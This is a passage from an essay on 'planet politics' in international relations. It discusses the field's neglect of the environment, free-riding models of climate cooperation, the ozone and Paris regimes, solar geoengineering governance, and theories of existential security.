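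Green and Hale also looked for causes. About 7 per cent of American IR scholars work on the environment as a main or secondary interest, roughly three times the share of articles on it. These scholars are no more activist than their colleagues, and their articles are no more likely to recommend policies. The scholars are more often women, who publish less in the top journals, but Green and Hale could not tell whether bias against women holds back the subject or the other way round. Graduate teaching may also matter. Jeff Colgan studied reading lists for graduate IR seminars at 42 universities and found no article from *Global Environmental Politics*. Only 13 of the 2,069 readings matched a search for environmental terms.

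Burke and colleagues suspected that the threat of nuclear war had led IR scholars to overlook ecology. Green and Hale offer a more mundane but better-supported explanation. Students are rarely taught the subject, and those who take it up anyway have good reason to send their work to specialist journals, which makes it even rarer in the leading ones.

No count of the leading journals seems to cover the years since 2021. Murteza's *From Challenging the Limits to the Limits of Challenging* (2025) examined environmental articles up to 2024, but only in three Turkish journals, and it focused more on how critical the articles were than on how many there were. The claim that IR still ignores the planet therefore relies on figures that are at least five years old.

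### What a keyword search misses

Falkner (2026), in *Historicizing Global Environmental Politics*, describes a mature field that dates from the 1970s, with its own textbooks, handbooks and journals, and sees good reasons to treat it as a subdiscipline of IR. Much of its work never uses the word "Anthropocene". A 1995 article on the ozone treaties, for example, predates the term in its present sense, which dates from 2000. Moody read the abstracts in *Global Environmental Politics* and found that all the articles were about the environment, but even a broader search, for four climate terms, had missed more than half of them.

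Counts of articles also leave out books, such as Eckersley's *The Green State*. Surveys can miss relevant scholars too. TRIP's *Faculty Survey Methodology* explains that the sample comes from politics departments, policy schools and university research institutes, so it would not normally include a geographer in a geography department who studies climate negotiations.

Green and Hale had anticipated the point about specialist journals. They replied that this was what worried them, because environmental scholars were writing mostly for one another. Specialist journals show that the research exists, but not that anyone who studies alliances or trade has read it.

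A keyword search can also overstate the discipline's interest in the planet. Moody found that many of the matching articles used climate change as a case study, for example by applying a general theory of bargaining to the climate talks. In *Bringing the climate into existence* (2024), Hannah Hughes, who had studied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, re-examined that work and found that even research on the body that assesses the changing climate could lack a relationship to it. A search for "climate change" would still have counted that research.

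The counts therefore test whether IR scholars study the environment, but in their manifesto Burke and colleagues also wanted scholars to change their basic assumptions. Green and Hale do not share that aim. They accept that the Anthropocene may raise deeper questions about capitalism and the survival of states, but they start from the assumption that "environmental politics are politics" and want colleagues to apply existing theories. If *International Organization* filled half its pages with studies of carbon markets, Green and Hale would be pleased, but Burke and colleagues would probably see more of what they call management of the environment.

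### The reception of planet politics

By 2020 there was enough writing on the subject for Simangan to review it in *International Affairs*, a general journal with many readers outside universities. The review, *Where is the Anthropocene?* (2020), lists planet politics alongside post-humanist IR, cosmopolitan views and ecological security as attempts to rebuild the discipline's theoretical foundations. Simangan criticises the discussion for tending to treat human experience as universal. Lövbrand, Mobjörk and Söder (2020) also describe growing scholarly efforts to find a new language for security, and cite the manifesto and Harrington's article as examples.

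Journals have since devoted whole issues to climate change. The issue that Hughes introduced appeared in *International Relations* in September 2024 and grew out of a roundtable at the International Studies Association's 2021 meeting. Its contributors felt that climate change was shaping world politics but that IR had not dealt with it adequately. The *Czech Journal of International Relations* followed in 2025 with an issue on the climate crisis, introduced by Krickel-Choi, a researcher at Lund University. She argues that, whatever its current state, IR has a duty to become a discipline that can help mitigate the crisis. Eight years after the manifesto, scholars were still introducing special issues with its complaint, but not all of them adopted its answers. Krickel-Choi turns instead to existentialism and social psychology.

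The main teaching text, *International Relations in the Anthropocene* (2021), has a similarly loose connection to the manifesto. David Chandler, Franziska Müller and Delf Rothe edited it for advanced students. Chandler had attacked the manifesto three years earlier, and Rothe had criticised the apocalyptic thinking in this kind of writing, but the editors share the manifesto's view that the discipline needs new foundations. In *Relaciones Internacionales en el Antropoceno*, Chandler, Rothe and Müller (2022) told Spanish-speaking readers that the new epoch calls traditional thinking about IR into question. The textbook is good evidence that the Anthropocene has become a topic in IR, but weaker evidence that planet politics has won people over.

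Few institutions use the manifesto's name or ideas. The Planet Politics Institute hosts the text on its website and campaigns for the coal treaty, so it aims much of its work at governments and the public. The British International Studies Association devoted a 90-minute roundtable to Burke and Fishel's latest book at its 2025 conference. It listed the session under the Environment and Climate Politics Working Group, so most of the audience probably already worked on the subject.

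### A big idea for IR

Hannes Peltonen, of the University of Tampere in Finland, had higher hopes, and asked in November 2017 on *The Duck of Minerva*, an IR blog, whether planet politics could be the discipline's "big idea". The phrase comes from Justin Rosenberg, who argues that IR borrows from other disciplines but has little to offer them, because it has no idea comparable to space in geography or time in history.

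Peltonen compared conventional IR to Newtonian physics, which works well except for very small and very large things. Anarchy between states is a useful starting point for studying alliances, but less so for studying pathogens or the climate. The comparison is attractive, but it overstates what planet politics has achieved. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory because it correctly predicted things that Newton's did not, such as how far starlight bends near the Sun, and planet politics has not yet produced a prediction of that kind.

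Peltonen also objected that people who speak for other species still speak on human terms to a human audience, and that nobody wants to protect every form of life, since doctors rightly try to wipe out some viruses. Peltonen wanted planet politics to cover the oceans, air and rock as well as living things, and to distinguish harmful uses of human power over the planet, such as heating it, from helpful ones. But an idea that joins politics to biology and geology would belong to no single discipline, so the more successful planet politics became, the less it could serve as IR's own big idea.

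A gloomier reply on the same blog pointed out that IR had considered human extinction long before, in the work of nuclear strategists such as Thomas Schelling, and had mostly treated it as a problem to manage through deterrence. It suggested that people who wanted to understand life on a damaged planet should perhaps leave IR. Few have left, at least partly because most of the jobs are in politics departments.

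Peltonen ended by suggesting that IR might one day borrow from planet politics, and there are signs of this. Lundborg's critique of Anthropocene thinking appeared in the *Review of International Studies*, a general journal. Katzenstein, whom American scholars ranked 18th in TRIP's 2017 list of the most influential people in the field, cites the manifesto in a chapter on how political scientists should think about uncertainty. He also answers the question in Mitchell's title, "Is IR Going Extinct?", with a plain no.

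Planet politics has become a fairly small specialism, mostly among scholars who already doubted realism and liberalism. Interest in climate change among mainstream scholars also had other sources. In 2015, a year before the manifesto, Robert Keohane, who was second on the 2017 list, complained about the discipline's "slow response" to climate change. Even that more conventional effort is incomplete. Moyer and Meisel (2026), in *Climate change modelling and international relations*, still find a crucial gap between IR theory and the models researchers use to project the future climate. Green and Hale doubt that appeals to scholars will close such gaps, and expect little to change until younger scholars can see a career in environmental politics.

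## Is the state system the cause of the failure?

Even with many more environmental specialists, the discipline would still have to work out whether anarchy is the reason governments fail the planet. Burke and colleagues blame the system of bargaining states, and Waltz saw no way out of that system. Both views imply that countries will do little about a shared danger when acting is costly, and economists have a simple model that explains why.

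### Ten states and one emission cut

In a simple model, ten identical states can each make one cut in emissions. A cut costs the state that makes it 6 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that cuts alone pays 6 and gets 1, so it loses 5. If all ten cut, each pays 6 and gets 10, so it gains 4. But each would gain 9 as a free rider, by letting the other nine cut while it does not. Since nobody can make the others cut, none does, and each misses the gain of 4.

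If a new technology lowers the cost to 0.5, each state gains 0.5 by cutting, whatever the others do. All ten therefore cut without a treaty or a world government, and each ends up 9.5 better off.

| Cost of the cut | Gain from cutting alone | Gain if all ten cut | Result with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | All ten cut |
| 3 | −2 | 7 | None cuts |
| 6 | −5 | 4 | None cuts |
| 12 | −11 | −2 | None cuts, and none should |

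Anarchy is the same in every row of the table, but it does harm only when an emissions cut costs more than 1, its value to the state that makes it, and less than 10, its value to everyone. States would make a cheaper cut out of self-interest, and even a world government would not make a more expensive one. Anarchy's share of the climate problem therefore depends on how many of the necessary cuts cost between 1 and 10, and that number changes as technology improves.

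Whether the state system causes failure also depends on the issue. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) observe in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on climate change. A country can close its market to a partner that breaks a trade deal, but it cannot withhold a stable climate from a country that keeps burning coal. The same states have built a much stronger regime for trade than for climate, though they have no authority above them in either case.

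### Winners and losers at home

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, which the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger consider a serious mistake. In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), they argued that climate policy is mostly a fight inside countries between people who gain from it and people who lose, such as the owners of a wind farm and the workers at a coal mine. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty restrains free riders.

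Cases that fit a domestic explanation of climate policy are easy to find. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before governments agreed on the UN climate convention. After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union, Japan and Canada all ratified it the following year, even though the world's largest emitter would contribute nothing. Australia began charging for carbon in July 2012 and stopped in July 2014 after electing a new government, although other countries' policies had barely changed in between.

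Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. In their account, the 2020 article assumes that free riding would make governments match each other's policies and do nothing without an agreement, but standard models imply neither. In the ten-state example, if *k* other states cut, a state gets *k* by refusing and *k* − 5 by cutting. Refusing is better by 5 whether *k* is nine or zero, so the state has no reason to change its policy when another country joins or quits. And if each state had several possible cuts at different costs, it would make the cheapest ones without any agreement. Europe's calm response to Bush is therefore not evidence against the model.

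Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) repeated their charge in the title of their reply to Kennard and Schnakenberg, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, and I think most readers of the model would agree, but their defence has a drawback.

 

A theory that fits both reaction and indifference is hard to test. The 2020 article had already made a related criticism, that free riding and domestic conflict often lead to the same observed policies. The Australian reversal is better evidence, because neither the cost of the cuts nor other countries' behaviour changed enough to explain it.

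Evidence on reciprocity is thin. To measure it, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone's *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* divides the emissions cuts pledged by the rest of the world by those pledged by the United States. The ratio is between 2.5 and 10.8, and they suggest that American policy can prompt pledges elsewhere. But the United States produces about a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, so the ratio would be about nine if every country independently pledged the same percentage cut. The ratio also counts pledges, which are easier to make than actual cuts.

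Surveys of the public give Aklin and Mildenberger more support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish or shame countries that polluted. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only when the pledge was unconditional. These studies measured the views of the public, not of ministers, but they weaken the case for diplomats holding back an offer until other countries act.

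Both explanations can be true. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, combines them, starting from the very concentrated costs that climate policy imposes on fossil fuel producers. Producers pass those costs on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy, and governments that give in to this lobbying then behave like free riders abroad.

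India's air pollution is a useful comparison because the problem is largely domestic. Sulphur dioxide from Indian power stations harms mostly Indians, and the national government has full authority over the plants. In 2015 it gave them two years to install equipment that removes the gas. It then extended the deadline several times, and in July 2025 it exempted most of the plants. Free riding by other countries played no part in this. A planetary agency that tried to close the same power stations would have to deal with the same owners and the same worries about electricity prices.

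The European Union offers a contrasting test because its members have given up some of their sovereignty. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* notes that Kyoto prompted the Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Poland later asked the EU's court to overturn a reform meant to support the carbon price, arguing that it should have required unanimity, but lost in 2018. The Union's emissions are now more than a third below their 1990 level, though the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe accounts for some of that. Authority above the state seems to help with expensive cuts, at least among countries that agreed to it beforehand.

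### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest example for defenders of the state system. Every UN member has joined it, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

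The payoffs were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that, even if no other country adopted the controls, they would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers. The United States was therefore like the ten states when a cut costs 0.5. Domestic politics also helped. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), endorsed international limits in 1986, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

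Other countries had less to gain, so negotiators changed their incentives by banning trade with outsiders and, in 1990, creating a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The ten-state example shows how a trade measure can work. Suppose again that a cut costs 6, but that each state that cuts also restricts trade with those that do not, and each restriction costs the refuser 1. (This ignores what the restrictions cost the states that impose them.) If six others have cut, a state gets 6 + 1 − 6 = 1 by joining them and 6 − 6 = 0 by refusing, so it joins. If only four have cut, joining yields −1 and refusing still yields 0. Once enough states have cut, the rest follow, but no state wants to go first. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly find that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination problem.

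Burke and colleagues set ozone aside as an easier problem. They have a point, since a few dozen companies made CFCs and almost everybody uses energy. But by making this exception, they concede that the state system can deal with a planetary danger when the economics are favourable. Dalby gives the Montreal Protocol more credit in the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues. He attributes its success to a flexible design that encouraged research and innovation, and to its focus on practices rather than territories.

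The protocol also departs from the consensus rule that the manifesto blames for delay. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, although in practice they have always reached consensus. Enforcement has been less formal. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about a year. This happened without a global enforcement body, but China had little to lose by closing some small foam factories.

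### Paris and the warming projections

Burke and colleagues wrote in 2016 that emissions were heading towards 3.7 to 5.5°C of warming. The newest projections are lower. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep all their latest pledges.

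The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. From the manifesto's range, the projection has fallen by 0.9 to 2.7 degrees. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper, puts the path at the time of the Paris Agreement at around 4°C, and Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* reports a fall of about one degree since 2015. But UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gives 3 to 3.5°C as the projection when governments adopted the agreement, which leaves an improvement of only 0.2 to 0.7 degrees. The manifesto's range seems to describe a world with no further climate policy, for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 3.7 to 4.8°C in 2014. Some of the apparent progress from that baseline had already happened when Burke and colleagues were writing.

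UNEP's warming projections fell by 0.3 degrees between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but a third of that drop came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

Actual emissions have not fallen over the past decade. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). This was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, and fossil fuel emissions still rose. Annual growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent before 2016 to 0.8 per cent since. Over the decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

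It is unclear how much of the slowdown the treaties caused. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role, but a UN agency is not a neutral judge of a UN treaty. The agreement has given governments a regular occasion to announce targets, and net zero pledges now cover about 70 per cent of global emissions. But a country that meets its target might have had the same emissions without it. In a thread on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that the countries on track for their pledges have typically set unambitious ones, much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

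Cheaper technology probably explains more. According to UNEP's summary, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted. In 2000, before Kyoto was in force, Germany passed the main law behind the subsidies that made solar panels cheap. Treaties helped to create demand for the panels, so the two causes are hard to separate. In the model's terms, though, most of the progress seems to have come from lowering the cost of a cut towards 0.5 rather than from persuading states to pay 6.

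A larger share of the remaining work is expensive. UNEP has given up on keeping warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. Its most ambitious remaining path has a two-thirds chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

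The path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. At an assumed $100 a tonne, that would cost $32 trillion. Solar farms earn revenue from electricity, and closing a coal plant cleans the local air, but a country that pays to pump carbon dioxide underground gains little except its share of the benefits of a cooler planet. Free riding will therefore be a bigger problem for removal than it has been for solar power.

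### Leaving treaties and making new ones

The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026 and the Paris Agreement on 27 January. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States is still a member.

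These decisions are good evidence that nobody can hold a powerful state to a treaty, but weaker evidence that anarchy caused the failure. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. It was equally sovereign throughout, but each reversal followed a change of president. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the latest exit would cancel about 0.1 degrees of progress. Carbon Brief reports that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the recent American policy reversals.

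The Trump administration has also opposed other countries' efforts to cut emissions. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization were due to adopt a charge on emissions from shipping. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A free rider should welcome other countries' cuts, since it benefits from them without making its own, but a government that wants to protect its oil and gas exporters has good reason to oppose them. The threats therefore fit Aklin and Mildenberger's account much better than the ten-state model.

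International law has moved the other way. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court found that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they belong to no climate treaty. A government's national target must reflect its highest possible ambition, and a state that breaches its duties may owe compensation. The court added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels could be a wrongful act.

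Burke and colleagues had wanted the law to recognise something like this, and the International Court of Justice, an old court whose judges are elected by states, did so. The opinion is not binding. National courts can rely on it, but a state that wants to sue the United States at the International Court would normally need American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

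Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026. It covers the ocean beyond national waters, nearly half the surface of the planet, and lets its members create protected areas there. If they cannot reach consensus, three quarters of them can decide, though a dissenting member can opt out on limited grounds. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The treaty also leaves fishing largely to existing regional organisations and seabed mining to a separate authority, so the new protected areas may not keep out the activities that do the most damage.

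Governments have made less progress on pandemics. The agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 is still not in force, and it does not give the WHO the powers that Blake and Gilman want for a planetary agency. Its negotiators put off the hardest question, how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses will get a share of the resulting vaccines, and planned to settle it in an annex by May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. In the H-Diplo roundtable, Dalby argues that the WHO's deference to states hampered its investigations and the coordination of the response to COVID-19. The new agreement leaves most of that deference in place. Dalby's criticism is reasonable, but the WHO depends on governments for access to their territory, and they might have restricted that access if it had been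 less deferential.

### What the record favours

Several developments support the manifesto's case against the state system. Total emissions are higher than when it was written, and the largest economy easily left the institutions meant to reduce them. In the pandemic talks, governments refused to give up control even after millions of deaths. In the European Union, majority voting has overcome objections that would have blocked a decision at the UN. The need to remove carbon on a vast scale may be the strongest evidence, because this is where states acting in their own interest will do least.

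Their opponents can point to the recovery of the ozone layer, the High Seas Treaty and the fall in projected warming, all of which happened in a world of sovereign states. India's power stations are evidence against any claim that abolishing anarchy would be enough. Aklin and Mildenberger's work partly supports Lieven, who wants a national consensus for climate policy, and Eckersley, who wants to change whom governments answer to, since both proposals would change politics within the state.

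American withdrawals fit both positions. Burke and Fishel could say that a better system would not let one election undo a planetary agreement, and their opponents could say that any system will depend on winning such elections. The court's opinion also fits both, because states created the court and can ignore it.

Anarchy seems to explain why countries avoid the most expensive emissions cuts, and why nobody can stop a large country from leaving an agreement. It does not explain why so many governments pass up cuts that would benefit their own citizens. Burke and Fishel's more recent argument that states depend on extraction fits those failures better than the manifesto's original complaint about diplomacy. The coal treaty they propose would have to deal with both problems, and a government that cannot stand up to its own mine owners is unlikely to sign it.

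## Nuclear weapons, geoengineering and artificial intelligence

Governments and companies develop nuclear weapons, solar geoengineering and artificial intelligence (AI) deliberately, often for fear that a rival will do so first, whereas coal warms the planet as a side effect of producing something people want. Like coal, these technologies could harm people far from where someone decided to use them, so they are a good test of how far an argument about the biosphere extends. Writers on planet politics have treated nuclear weapons as a precedent and argued at length about geoengineering, but have written very little about AI.

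### The bomb as a precedent

Burke and colleagues begin their main argument in August 1945. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Niels Bohr and other scientists who had worked on the bomb believed it had overturned the principles of war. The strategist Bernard Brodie hoped that nuclear war would stay unlikely long enough for society to "adjust its politics to its physics". The manifesto's question, whether we can match the planet with our politics, echoes this phrase. According to the manifesto, a brief effort to ban the weapons or govern them jointly ended in 1948, when talks in the UN Atomic Energy Commission failed. After that, the bomb was a matter for generals and for bargaining between states.

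American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the failed plan in March 1946. The manifesto does not describe the plan, although the plan closely resembles later designs for planetary institutions. Its drafters reasoned that inspectors could not prevent an arms race, because the same uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb and inspectors cannot tell which a government intends. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any government that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The plan would spread the plants across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead.

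Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the UN that June, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Simon Dalby writes in the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues that Baruch's plan, or something like it, offered a glimpse of a different world. It may have, but the episode is an awkward precedent for planet politics. The plan would have given experts a narrow task, as Blake and Gilman favour, and prevented states from vetoing decisions, as Burke and Fishel favour. The lack of a veto was one reason it failed. Each side also feared that moving first would leave it defenceless, and no voting rule would have removed that fear.

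The bargaining that followed also achieved more than the manifesto acknowledges. Most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their reactors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. That is still enough to destroy most cities. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Nobody knows how much of the peace between nuclear powers is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

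Katzenstein observes that people now discuss climate change as though the threat of nuclear war did not exist. He adds that ten weapons used on cities could cause something close to a nuclear winter. The better-known studies assume about a hundred weapons, each as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but even that is less than 1 per cent of the world's stockpile.

### New substances and new organisms

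The manifesto refers to nine planetary boundaries but lists only eight. It omits "novel entities", which covers genetically modified organisms as well as synthetic chemicals and plastics. The omission is probably a slip, but this boundary is the most closely related to technology. A virus altered in a laboratory would fall under it, since it is a modified organism that could spread through the living world.

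Burke and colleagues mention neither engineered pathogens nor AI. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for banning coal but do not discuss how well it has worked. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

A planetary approach is quite well suited to engineered viruses, because Blake and Gilman's Planetary Pandemic Agency would need the same laboratories, vaccines and powers to deal with them as with natural ones. Finding weapons laboratories would be harder. Governments hide them from their rivals, and an agency with the power to search them would face the objections that defeated Baruch's plan.

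### Dimming the sun

Burke and colleagues reject both "terraforming", the re-engineering of a planet to suit people, and plans to colonise space. They see these as attempts to escape human dependence on the Earth. Yet they also want carbon dioxide brought down to 350 parts per million, which would almost certainly mean removing a great deal of it from the air. Removal on that scale fits a widely used Royal Society definition of geoengineering, quoted by Katzenstein: the "deliberate large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment" to counteract climate change. The manifesto's climate target therefore depends on a kind of technology that Burke and colleagues distrust on philosophical grounds.

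Most of the argument is about the other main kind, solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would release sulphur compounds about 20 kilometres up, where they would form a thin haze. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had a similar effect, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Scientific interest has grown quickly. Katzenstein reports that a large climate science conference, held once a decade, had almost nothing on geoengineering in 2011 but hundreds of papers, talks and posters on it ten years later. In 2024, researchers tried brightening clouds to cool the water around the Great Barrier Reef.

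The haze would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. It might worsen droughts affecting hundreds of millions of people, and it could make solar panels less effective. Someone would also have to renew the haze for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. If the flights stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump within a few years to the level they would have reached without the haze, giving farmers and forests much less time to adapt.

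Dalby argues in the roundtable that the rich and powerful have already "effectively become geoengineers" through investments that change the atmosphere. Leaving the climate alone is indeed no longer an option. But a government that ran a fleet of spraying aircraft would have to choose a temperature for the world, which a company does not do when it builds a coal plant.

The main reason to expect trouble is that cooling the planet could be cheap. One estimate from 2018 put a modest programme at about $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. Suppose that one of ten states can cool the planet at a cost to itself of 0.5. Milder summers are worth 2 to that state and 1 to each of five others, but the rains fail in the remaining four, which lose 3 each. The state gains 1.5 by going ahead, while the ten together lose 5.5. Under anarchy, states do too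 little to cut emissions because each leaves the cost to others, but they could do too much to cool the planet because one state can act for everybody without asking. The economist Martin Weitzman called this risk of excessive action the "free driver" problem.

A lone government might not succeed at geoengineering. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Aircraft that have to fly every week for decades are easy to track, and the four states whose rains had failed might well shoot them down. A great power, or several states acting together, would be much harder to stop. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind.

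The British government's research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate, including how governments might decide whether to do it. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) summarises two studies it funded on this question. Sovereignty and strategic competition tended to drive the negotiations more than concern for the climate did, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts. This is consistent with Waltz's theory, but it is a problem for Blake and Gilman's proposed Planetary Atmospheric Steward, which would put experts in charge. If such a body could also decide how much sunlight reached India or Brazil, governments would have strong reasons to fight over its membership.

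### An agreement not to use it

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by Frank Biermann, whose work on governing the Earth system the manifesto recommends, proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would promise to:

- stop public funding for the development of solar geoengineering
- ban outdoor experiments on their territory
- refuse patents for the technology
- not deploy it, even if somebody else had developed it
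- oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies

The campaign's own list, *Statements of Public Agencies*, records the idea's spread. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after an American start-up had released balloons of sulphur dioxide there. African environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism that August, and the European Parliament asked for an agreement in November. In July 2025 the African ministers rejected solar geoengineering "unequivocally" and asked for a UN General Assembly resolution.

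Governments have not concluded an agreement on solar geoengineering. They came closest to a real negotiation in February 2024, when Switzerland proposed a resolution at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, describe this as one of the first intense international negotiations on the subject. The African countries, supported by Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu, wanted a commitment to non-use, but the talks ended without a resolution. In November 2026 ARIA wrote that nobody had yet agreed who would decide whether to use the technology, who would control it, or on what terms.

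Supporters of non-use made a new legal case the same month, just after the UN climate conference in Antalya had ended without its main decision. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their article, whose lead author is the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. Precaution normally means holding back an activity until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. The article argues that any solar geoengineering programme large enough to produce that evidence would impose the risks it was meant to measure. It concludes that states should rule out development and outdoor experiments as well as deployment, but leave ordinary research on the atmosphere alone.

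This argument is stronger against large tests than small ones. A balloon experiment can show how particles clump together at high altitude without affecting anyone's weather, although it cannot show how 15 years of spraying would change the monsoon in Maharashtra. Precaution also applies to the alternative, which on current policies is 2.8°C of warming. A frightened government might start spraying in 2050 anyway, and without earlier tests it would know less about the consequences. Wewerinke-Singh replies that the technology would make it easier to go on emitting. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics, which the principle of precaution cannot settle.

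The disagreement is mostly about research. In May 2026 a working paper from the UN Environment Programme also concluded that solar geoengineering is not a viable response at present, but that it is prudent to continue research under global oversight. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) has announced a platform with international partners to make the governance of such research clearer and more accountable.

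As with the proposed coal treaty, the states most inclined to break a non-use agreement could stay out of it. But the agreement would be much easier to conclude, because no country depends on solar geoengineering yet. Ordinary diplomacy produced a similar ban in the 1970s, when governments agreed to prohibit hostile uses of weather modification after the United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam to wash out supply routes. That treaty allows peaceful uses, a gap the campaigners now want to close.

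### One theory for every man-made threat

Nathan Sears wanted a single theory for all the ways humanity could destroy itself. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), he argues that this capacity has revolutionized the material conditions of politics. He examines which forms of protection still work against the means of destruction that exist at a given time. For example, once cannon could knock down a castle's walls, lords could no longer protect the people inside. Larger states with armies and defended borders took over that role, but borders do not stop a hydrogen bomb or a warming atmosphere. Sears concludes that the balance of power, the division of the world into states and the doctrine of self-help no longer suit these dangers, so security should mean the survival of humanity.

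Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, sets out a policy framework in which humankind is the referent object but nation states and global institutions remain the main actors. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies the framework to nuclear weapons. The historian Michael Bess takes a similar view of climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and believes that each needs planet-level instruments.

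Olaf Corry, who argues that the existence of many societies matters, is wary of this. In *Existential security*, a reply with nearly the same title, Hobson and Corry (2023) object that the word "humanity" hides large differences in who creates the risks and who is exposed to them. They also distinguish a threat, which is close and direct, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. Emergency measures against a threat can end when it passes, but measures against every possible risk have no natural end, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has followed this logic as far as worldwide surveillance. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would in practice be the work of "a global security elite".

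The warning is reasonable, but it applies more to some dangers than to others. Watching everyone who might alter a virus would be very intrusive, unlike watching the few sites that can enrich uranium. Treating all man-made threats as one change in the conditions of security hides such differences, which matter a great deal for anyone designing an institution.

| Danger | Who can cause it | What a state gives up by holding back | How easily outsiders can detect it |
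|---|---|---|---|
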